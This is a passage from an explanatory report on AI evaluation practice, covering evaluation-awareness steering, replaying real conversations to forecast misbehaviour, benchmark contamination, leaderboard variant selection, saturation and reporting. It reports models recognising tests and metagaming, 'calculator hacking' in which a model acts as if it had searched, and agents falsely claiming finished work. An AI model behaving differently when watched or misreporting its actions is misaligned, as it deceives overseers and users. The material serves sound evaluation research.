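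By contrast, when Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards treating its input as a test, the success rate of attacks on it rose by 7.5 points. It fell by the same amount when they steered the model towards treating its input as real use. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

Steering can also change more than awareness. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Zhuang and Aranguri found that steering changed which kind of test the model suspected, and they cite work in which unrelated directions suppressed awareness as well as the intended one did. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with random directions of the same strength and check that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks. Even then, the evaluator should treat the steered result as a reason for caution about the unsteered one, not as an estimate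 of how the model will behave in use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids invented scenarios altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
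2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for a judge model, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

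The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files.

Models showed little sign of recognising replayed conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. They also looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, and found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests.

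In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A developer testing a new model would have it continue conversations that an older model had begun, and this difference may matter. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seems depends partly on which model originally wrote it, even after another model has rewritten up to nine of the last messages.

### How good the forecasts were

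On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the model. They improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but they made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcomes, which nobody on the team looked at until the next day.

The main result is that, among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 92% of cases. The comparison method, which used "Challenging Prompts" (real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave), was right in 54% of cases.

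The 92% and 54% represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled from three releases. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties, where the prompts elicited no extremist content from either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7, and the methods disagree on only two. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times. The simulation was probably better, but the evidence is much weaker than the percentages suggest.

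In the registered tests of forecast accuracy, the simulation was not more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). It was more accurate than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. The third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none.

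Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations in the simulation. The users' requests were unchanged, so any differences from its original replies had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve the simulation, though they can't control what users will ask.

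### A public version with WildChat

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

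For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. They were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less often, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold.

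For misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so an outside evaluator could reasonably use it to compare chatbots but not agents. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because all its conversations come from users of OpenAI's models.

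### What replay misses

Replay finds only misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 30 million. Evaluators therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and severe harms, even though models recognise those tests more easily.

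Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can manage a bank account and its predecessor couldn't, nobody will have asked the predecessor to do so.

Tools pose a further difficulty because their results depend on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with the company's coding agent. When they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of online services.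 Few evaluators outside OpenAI could assemble all of these resources.

The invented team can replay its own records. It takes 1,250 real conversations in which a user objected, without giving a reason, to a correct answer from A's model, and has both models write the next reply. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for the difference between their caving rates is about 2.1 percentage points, and no user has to deal with B's model. The team can also use A's replies to check the simulation. A's model should cave in about 15% of cases, as it did in the trial, and a replayed rate of 9% would suggest that the set-up differs from the product in some way. However, B's model would be defending answers that A's model wrote, and it might give those up more or less readily than its own.

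## Keeping a test informative as models train on it and improve

The invented team will want to run its caving test on later recipes, but the test may become less informative. New models may have trained on its questions or practised its format. Developers may have kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Or models may have improved so much that they all score about the same. The team can't tell from a single score which of these has happened, and each has a different remedy.

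| Process | How it works | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model trains on test items or their answers | Copies in the training data, memorised wording, lower scores on fresh items | Remove the copies, or use items the model can't have seen |
| Training on similar tasks | The model practises the kind of task in the test | Gains on this test but not on related ones | Give every model the same practice first |
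| Choosing by test score | Developers keep the luckiest of several variants | The winner does worse on fresh items, though it never trained on the old ones | Score the winner on new items |
| Real improvement | The model can do more | Gains on fresh items and related tests, with top scores near the ceiling | Write a harder test |

### Searching the training data

Contamination doesn't require anyone to cheat. Web pages quote benchmark questions, and developers generate practice problems from them. A developer can search its training data for text that overlaps with the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical search:

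1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, so that a document containing only the question gets a lower score than one containing the whole item.
2. List every run of eight consecutive tokens in the questions. Researchers call such runs n-grams, here with n = 8.
3. Look for the same runs in every training document.
4. Score the overlap, counting rare runs more than common ones and requiring a closer match for short items.
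5. Remove the documents that match.

The highest rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents in this search. The share of documents is a poor guide to the share of the test that has leaked, because a small share of a large collection can still be many documents. In a collection of 10 million, 0.026% is 2,600 documents, more than the number of items in many benchmarks.

The search also misses questions that someone has paraphrased or translated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such "semantic duplicates" in the public training data of a model called Olmo 3. They used software to find the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model to judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found duplicates of every problem in the programming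 test MBPP and of 76% of those in another, CodeForces. When they applied the filters that developers commonly use, no single one removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in data that the Olmo developers used for reinforcement learning. (The developers have since removed them.)

Some of these duplicates may not be contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such functions. A model that has learned from them really can flatten lists. The more important question is whether training on duplicates raises the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

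Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both those items and the half it hadn't seen, but didn't rise on a related test of detective stories. The detective test is a weak control, because Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on it before the training. In another experiment, duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, and accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the real data they searched, so the experiment shows that duplicates at this rate can raise scores, but not that published MuSR scores are too high.

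These results undermine the common practice of measuring contamination's effect by deleting the leaked items from the test and checking whether the score changes. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and similar devices, found that scores on the original and cleaned tests mostly differed by less than 2.5 points, which the developers took as a sign that contamination had little effect. But if training on leaked items raises scores on the rest of the test just as much, the two scores will agree however large the effect is.

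### Probing for memorisation

Outside evaluators usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model. One method uses the order of the items in the published file. That order is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole test in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. The published order would come first by luck only 1 time in 100. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that this method is statistically sound but detects only models trained on the file as a whole. It misses paraphrases and items that appeared separately in the training data. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. OpenAI probed for memorisation without them by questioning models about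 SWE-bench tasks.

### Fresh parallel tests

A probe can show that a model has seen a test, but not how much this raised its score. To measure that, evaluators write new items that match the old ones and compare the model's scores on both. The best-known example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models, matched to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

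Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.6), so memorisation probably explains part of the drop. But memorisation didn't account for everything these models could do, since Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems despite a 6% drop in accuracy.

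A parallel test is useful only to the extent that its problems match those in the original. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) examined the 50 GSM1k problems then public and found that software could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. Even a difference that people don't notice might make the new problems harder or easier for models.

Annual contests provide new test items with less effort. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, adjusting for how hard each was for human contestants. Many models did 10–20% better on the older edition than expected. But each edition has only 30 problems, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. All the models faced the same 60 problems, so a few unusual ones could also have shifted many scores in the same direction. QwQ-Preview-32B beat its expected score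 on the older edition by about 40%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Testing a model on questions released after its training data was collected can rule out contamination. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives results from American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected all of the model's training data and fixed its settings. Phi-4 did better than much larger models. Given the earlier Phi models' record on GSM1k, this result is more convincing than another high score on an old benchmark.

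For the invented team, it matters most whether one model's results worsen more than the other's on fresh questions. Suppose next year A's model caves on 11% of the old questions and 12% of the new ones, while the model from a later recipe caves on 6% and 13%. The later model looks 5 points better on the old questions but is 1 point worse on the new ones.

### Practising the task

A model can also score higher on a test because it has trained on similar tasks, even if it has never seen the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, distinguish this from contamination and do not consider it malpractice. Developers have good reason to train a model on questions like those its users will ask. But one model may then beat another only because it has had more practice at that kind of test.

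*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tests. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a judge model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is fair, but the experiment does show that the gains from training on data similar to a test can be largely specific to that kind of test.

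The remedy is to give every model the same training before the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) trained 61 models separately on the training examples for each of 24 benchmarks, kept the version of each model that did best on a validation set, and then tested it. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Tau is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without this training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on 88% of model pairs on average, instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

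Much of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from unequal preparation. However, all the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the method requires practice items and the ability to train the models. It also measures how good a model could become, which is useful to someone who plans to train it further but makes it the wrong method for measuring caving. If the team trained both models to resist empty objections before testing them, it would learn how well they respond to that training, not how often its users will lose a correct answer.

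The team can run related tests to check whether training on a test has improved the model's behavior more broadly. Suppose it adds 5,000 conversations to recipe B in which the model stands firm after "I don't think that's right", and the caving rate falls from 16% to 8%. If the rate also falls when users object in other words or name a wrong answer, the model has probably learned something general. If it falls only for the sentence used in training, the improvement is specific to the test.

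### The best of ten variants

Scores can rise even if no model has trained on the test items or anything like them. Suppose the team makes ten variants of recipe B that all cave equally often, measures the gap between each variant and A with a standard error of 1.45 points, and keeps the variant with the smallest gap. The best of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors better than the mean, so the chosen variant will on average look 1.54 × 1.45, or about 2.2 points, better than it is. If the true gap is 5 points, the team can expect to measure a gap of about 2.8, which appears to be within its margin of 3.

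The effect is smaller when the variants answer the same questions, because their chance errors are then correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain falls to about 1.6 points.

The team's decision rule gives some protection because it requires the whole 95% interval to lie below 3 points. A single variant with a true gap of exactly 3 points has a 2.5% chance of passing. But with ten such variants and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The team should therefore choose a variant using one set of questions and score it once on another, so that the winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

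*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers from Cohere and several other institutions, examines this kind of selection among models that developers tested privately on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic groups. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

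Arena replied that the intervals around those two ratings overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer can gain from noise by submitting several copies of a model and publishing only the highest rating. With a standard error of about 11 points, publishing the higher-rated of two identical copies would add 6 points on average, and publishing the highest-rated of 27 would add about 21.

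Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It rejected a simulation in the paper that suggested gains of around 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. This objection seems right, and the paper's figures for the simulation are also inconsistent (about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another).

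New votes remove the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not the advantage of suiting Arena's voters especially well. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit of testing, which it is if voters prefer what users need.

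In response to the criticism, Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it would mark some ratings as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing the score of every variant and limiting how many a developer can test at once. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could then work out the effect of selection themselves.

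### Why rankings can outlast scores

Statisticians advise researchers to keep test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers have put theirs on the internet and reused them for years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both studies of training on the test task, discusses why this worked. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but models rank in largely the same order on both. When researchers retrained the main image-recognition designs of the 2010s on a deliberately messy set of web images, they got the same ranking as on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the time.

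A ranking changes only if new conditions affect some models much more than others. If years of reuse have inflated every score by 8 points, the ranking stays the same. Such uniform inflation was plausible when everyone trained on the same images. Language models train on different and often secret data, so some are much better prepared for a given test than others. Hardt compares them to students and would rather have the better student than the one who crammed, so he proposes giving every model the same practice before the test.

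He sees two further problems. Many leaderboards combine results from several tasks into one ranking, so adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest. And as models overtake the people who grade them, judge models can't fully replace those people. When a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

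Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recommends asking which property of a benchmark still holds: the order of the models, the level of their scores, or the link between the benchmark and what it should measure. A researcher looking for promising ideas may need only the order. The team needs more than the order because its rule allows B to be up to 3 points worse than A, and a ranking doesn't show the size of the gap.

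### Measuring saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart and their scores are near its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into an index, which they calculated for 60 benchmarks from the scores of the top five models on each:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

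The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high.

The saturation index uses a standard error calculated as if a test had only the square root of its real number of items. Some of the benchmarks have a few dozen items and others hundreds of thousands, and the adjustment keeps size from dominating the results. It can also make the same scores show very high saturation instead of moderate saturation. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 500 items, the adjustment reduces the item count to about 22, which gives a standard error of 9.4 points, an R of 0.21 and an index of 0.96. With all 500 items, the standard error is 2.0 points, R is 1.01 and the index is 0.36.

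By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were in the very high group. When the sample size is reduced, the order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the new and original results. But only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category, so the count of 29 is much less certain than the order. The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. Five models that all scored 30% would give a high value, although scores could still rise a long way. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to separate from saturation in practice.

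Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%), but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more items.

Akhtar and colleagues' most surprising finding is that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but they count only 8 private benchmarks in the conference version of the paper and 4 in another version. If 4 out of 8 were saturated, the 95% interval for the true proportion would run from 22% to 78%, so secrecy could make a large difference without showing up in these data. Keeping a test private also protects only against contamination. The test will still saturate once models learn to solve it without having seen the answers.

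Models can reach a test's ceiling by becoming more able, as they did on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The tier was useful for measuring this large improvement, but no later model can gain more than 2.4 points on it.

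Models with nearly equal scores can still differ in ways that matter. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes two leading coding models, released in the same week of February 2026, that had almost the same benchmark results. People found the differences by using them, especially on long tasks. New tests can sometimes capture such differences. Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* notes that models outgrew the easier question-answering tests around the time of GPT-4 and that researchers then found harder ones, though finding them now takes more ingenuity.

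### Secret, refreshed and generated tests

| Kind of test | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Developers can't easily train on the items | Outsiders can't check the items for faults |
| Refreshed | New items appear after a model's training | Editions differ in difficulty |
| Generated | Software can make new versions at any time | The versions may all be variants of a few problems |

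Evaluators have to send a secret test's questions to a company to test its model, so the test can leak. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore kept some extra GSM1k problems out of the test so they could check for a leak later. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a secret test set and a public leaderboard, mentions encryption and promises from developers not to train on the items as other options. Secrecy doesn't stop developers from choosing the variant that scores best if they can submit many and see each score. It also makes faulty items harder to find. Outsiders repaired SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, which they could not have done if the tasks had been secret.

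LiveCodeBench keeps collecting problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can use only those released after a model's training data ends (*SOD*, 2026). Whether a problem is new therefore depends on the model. *USA* (2026), a study of how to train language agents, notes that its own test, a contest from February 2026, is new only to models whose training data ends before then.

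Editions differ in difficulty, so a team should never compare this year's score on new items with last year's score on old ones. The invented team keeps a copy of A's model and runs it on every edition. If that model caves on 11% of last year's questions and 14% of this year's, the new questions probably make models cave more often. A new recipe whose model caves on 13% of this year's questions is then slightly better than A, although it would look 2 points worse against A's score from last year.

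Generated tests such as GSM-Symbolic are the easiest to renew. They prevent a model from reciting a memorised answer, but Zhang, Da and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in a problem covers only a tiny part of what a new problem could contain. In the MuSR experiment, training on rewritten items raised scores across the whole benchmark, so a model that has practised on a template will have an advantage on every new version of it.

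The team combines the approaches. It keeps its questions secret from outside developers and from the people who assemble its own training data, replaces a third of the questions each year, and shows the whole set to independent reviewers who have agreed not to share it.

### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding how a benchmark will end when designing it. The team adopts these rules:

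1. Stop using a test to rank models when it can no longer detect a difference that matters. Telling a model with a true score of 98% from one with 99% takes about 2,300 items for an 80% chance of success if the results are uncorrelated. A test with 500 items would need replacing well before that point.

2. Work out the real ceiling. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score only about 97%. A score clearly above that suggests that the model has learned the wrong answers, which is evidence of contamination.

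3. Replace the items if a fresh set changes the gap between two models by more than the decision can tolerate. For the team, a change of 2 points would be serious, because the whole margin is 3. Both sets have to be large enough to measure such a change.

4. Keep a saturated test as a minimum requirement. If every recent model caves in less than 1% of conversations, the test can't rank them, but it will still catch a new recipe that caves in 5%.

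5. Publish the items after retirement, on conditions set in advance. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open models of separate origin reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first. *Benchmark Inflation* gives the deadline as the end of 2025, so even an advance commitment can slip. Once the items are public, other researchers can check whether the scores deserved the trust that people placed in them.

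## Combining results, reporting them and reaching a decision

The invented team has now measured compute, caving, robustness, voters' preferences and behaviour in longer scenarios. No recipe is best on every measure, but the team still has to choose one. Evaluators usually turn many results into a decision in one of three ways.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Multiply each score by a weight and add them up | A high score can make up for a dangerous failure |
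| Minimum standards | The model has to pass each test separately | A good model may fail one of many tests by chance |
| Profile | Report the results side by side with no total | Readers have to weigh the results themselves |

Suppose an evaluator scores two models out of 100 on accuracy, on keeping correct answers under pressure and on refusing dangerous requests. The first model scores 80, 89 and 95, and the second scores 95, 95 and 74. Both average 88, but the second model helps with 26% of the dangerous requests and the first with 5%.

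An average also sets how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another, often without anyone having chosen that rate. If the team averaged each recipe's percentage saving in compute with the percentage of correct answers its model keeps, A would score (0 + 88.75) ÷ 2, or 44.4, and B would score (28 + 83.75) ÷ 2, or 55.9. B would keep winning until its caving rate passed 39%. To choose better weights, the team would need to say how much compute a lost correct answer is worth. Averages are more reasonable when a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another, as with caving rates on different subjects weighted by how often users ask about them.

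Minimum standards prevent this kind of trade, but each extra standard gives a recipe another chance to fail. A recipe with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 33% chance of passing them all. A team should therefore set standards only for qualities it would not trade away, and make those tests large enough to limit failures due to chance.

A profile suits publication because readers have different uses in mind. It is a poor basis for a decision on its own, since people who already favour B can point to the rows where B does well. The team therefore publishes a profile but bases its decision on two minimum standards.

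### What a merged scale can tell a reader

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks without simply averaging them. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Software then finds the values that best fit all the scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 88%. NIST's statistical model of question difficulty works in much the same way, but with single questions instead of whole benchmarks.

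This lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. They can also follow progress over years, because harder benchmarks take over as the easier ones saturate. The units are arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not "7% more capable" than one at 150.

A single number can't describe a model's strengths. Suppose two benchmarks, one of programming and one of mathematics, have the same difficulty and slope. A model that scores 88% on programming and 50% on mathematics will get about the same index as one that scores 69% on both, but a company that needs mathematics should prefer the second model. Any contamination or special practice that affects the benchmark scores also affects the index. And because the index measures capability, the models from recipes A and B could have the same index even if one caved far more often.

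### The verdict on recipe B

| Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| B saves at least 20% of the compute | 28% if its generated data serve four runs, 6% if they serve one | Only if the team reuses the data |
| B's caving rate is at most 3 points higher | 5 points higher (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8) | No |

The team keeps recipe A because the upper end of the interval is 7.8 points, and it had to be below 3. B had to meet both requirements and fails this one, so the team doesn't need to settle how many runs will share the data. If the team estimated the judge's accuracy separately for each model, the interval would widen to between −1.5 and 11.5, and B would still fail.

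The team can report that it has not shown B to be within the margin, but not that B exceeds the margin.

Running the same test again with more questions would probably be a waste. If the true gap were 3 points, the team would measure a gap of 5 or more only about one time in 12. Testing several models from each recipe would be more informative, since B's model may have turned out worse than its recipe usually produces. But this takes many models. Gaps of 5, 1 and 0 points from three pairs would average 2 points, but with so few pairs the margin of error would be about 6.6 points.

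The most promising course is to change B. The team could post-train B not to cave, then test the new version on fresh questions and check whether it still corrects real mistakes. If this reduced the true gap to 1 point, about 3,800 questions would give B an 80% chance of passing. The extra training counts towards B's compute. With the data shared over four runs, B can use about 3.7 × 10²¹ more operations per run before its compute saving falls below 20%, or 2.2 × 10²¹ if the team also counts B's extra trial runs.

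### Changing the rule after seeing the results

Someone who wants the cheaper recipe could now suggest a margin of 8 points, which B would just meet. With 10,000 empty objections a day to correct answers, that margin would allow 800 more withdrawn answers instead of 300 more. Someone else could suggest counting only the subjects that B's training data covered, or relying on the vote that B won with 55%. Each suggestion might have been defensible before the team saw the results, but the team now knows which ones favour B.

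A subtler change is to switch unless the data show that the gap exceeds 3 points. B would then pass, because the interval includes 3. This sounds like the original rule but reverses the burden of proof. A recipe with a true gap of 5 points would pass less than once in 2,000 tries under the original rule, but 72% of the time under the altered one. With 200 questions it would pass 91% of the time, so the team could improve B's chances by running a smaller, less precise test.

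The team may still decide that 3 points was too strict. In that case it should publish the verdict under the old rule, explain the new one, and apply the new one to data it hasn't yet seen.

### What to put in the report

Three recent documents cover much of what a report needs. One is NIST's AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which includes a part on analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, this part advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft also suggests considering item-level results as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

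In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide gives more detail on record-keeping. Evaluators should keep the full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings, including those they tried and discarded. In the guide, preregistration includes approving draft reports of the results before work on the model begins. The invented team could write one paragraph for each possible verdict in advance and fill in the numbers later, which would make it harder to soften the wording of an unwelcome result.

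The network's guide does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, such as the caving test, or how to interpret results. The team can use its advice on records but has to look elsewhere for advice on interpretation.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a form for describing the test itself. Its 27 questions cover context, scope, structure, method and alignment, where "alignment" means the reliability, validity and robustness of the test. Evaluators use it to record, among other things, whether the test is for developing a model, choosing between models, deciding on deployment or doing research. The purpose matters because a quick test that helps developers find bugs may be a poor basis for choosing a training recipe.

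The team's report combines the three documents.

| What to report | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and rule | Choose between A and B; 20% saving and 3-point margin, with the date the team set them |
| Property and exclusions | Withdrawing correct answers after an objection without a reason; not flattery or other pressure |
| Items | Source, sampling, defects found and repaired, checks for contamination |
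| Models and settings | Exact versions, instructions, temperature, reasoning budget, tools, safeguards on or off |
| Scoring | Judge version and instructions, 400 human labels, sensitivity and specificity |
| Results | Both rates, the gap with its interval, results by subject and wording |
| Compute | Operations for each part of training, and the number of runs sharing the data |
| Discarded work | Every variant of B, prompt and scoring rule that the team tried |
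| Signs of test recognition | How often each model mentioned being tested |
| Records | Logs of all conversations and verdicts, with trial runs marked as such |
| Claim | "B did not meet the caving requirement," with the conditions under which that holds |

If the questions have to stay secret, the team can publish results under item numbers and let an outside reviewer read the items.

### Criticisms of NIST's draft

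AI 800-2 was still a draft when the international network cited it in July 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. NIST has meanwhile turned to other kinds of evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asks for comments by 22 February on a draft about uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI.

The Princeton researchers mainly criticize AI 800-2 for concentrating on capability, so that evaluators who follow it may report average accuracy and miss rare, severe failures. They want evaluators to report worst outcomes and variation between runs as well. They also think a claim should depend on the intended use, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. They read transcripts of a simulated customer-service test and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common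 violations, which the final accuracy scores could not have shown.

In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups object that the draft contains too little about discrimination. They ask for separate results for each legally protected group in areas such as housing and employment. Separate results are useful because an average can hide poor results for a smaller group. If a model gives good advice to 95% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of users and to 60% of everyone else, its average is 91.5%.

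NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers by race. People checking the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that an evaluation can stop working when a company withdraws the judge model, so evaluators need a plan for replacing it. The groups want the guidance to recommend what to do when a test reveals harm. This seems their most widely useful request, because any evaluator can face this problem. Detailed rules on discrimination might fit better in guidance for particular industries.

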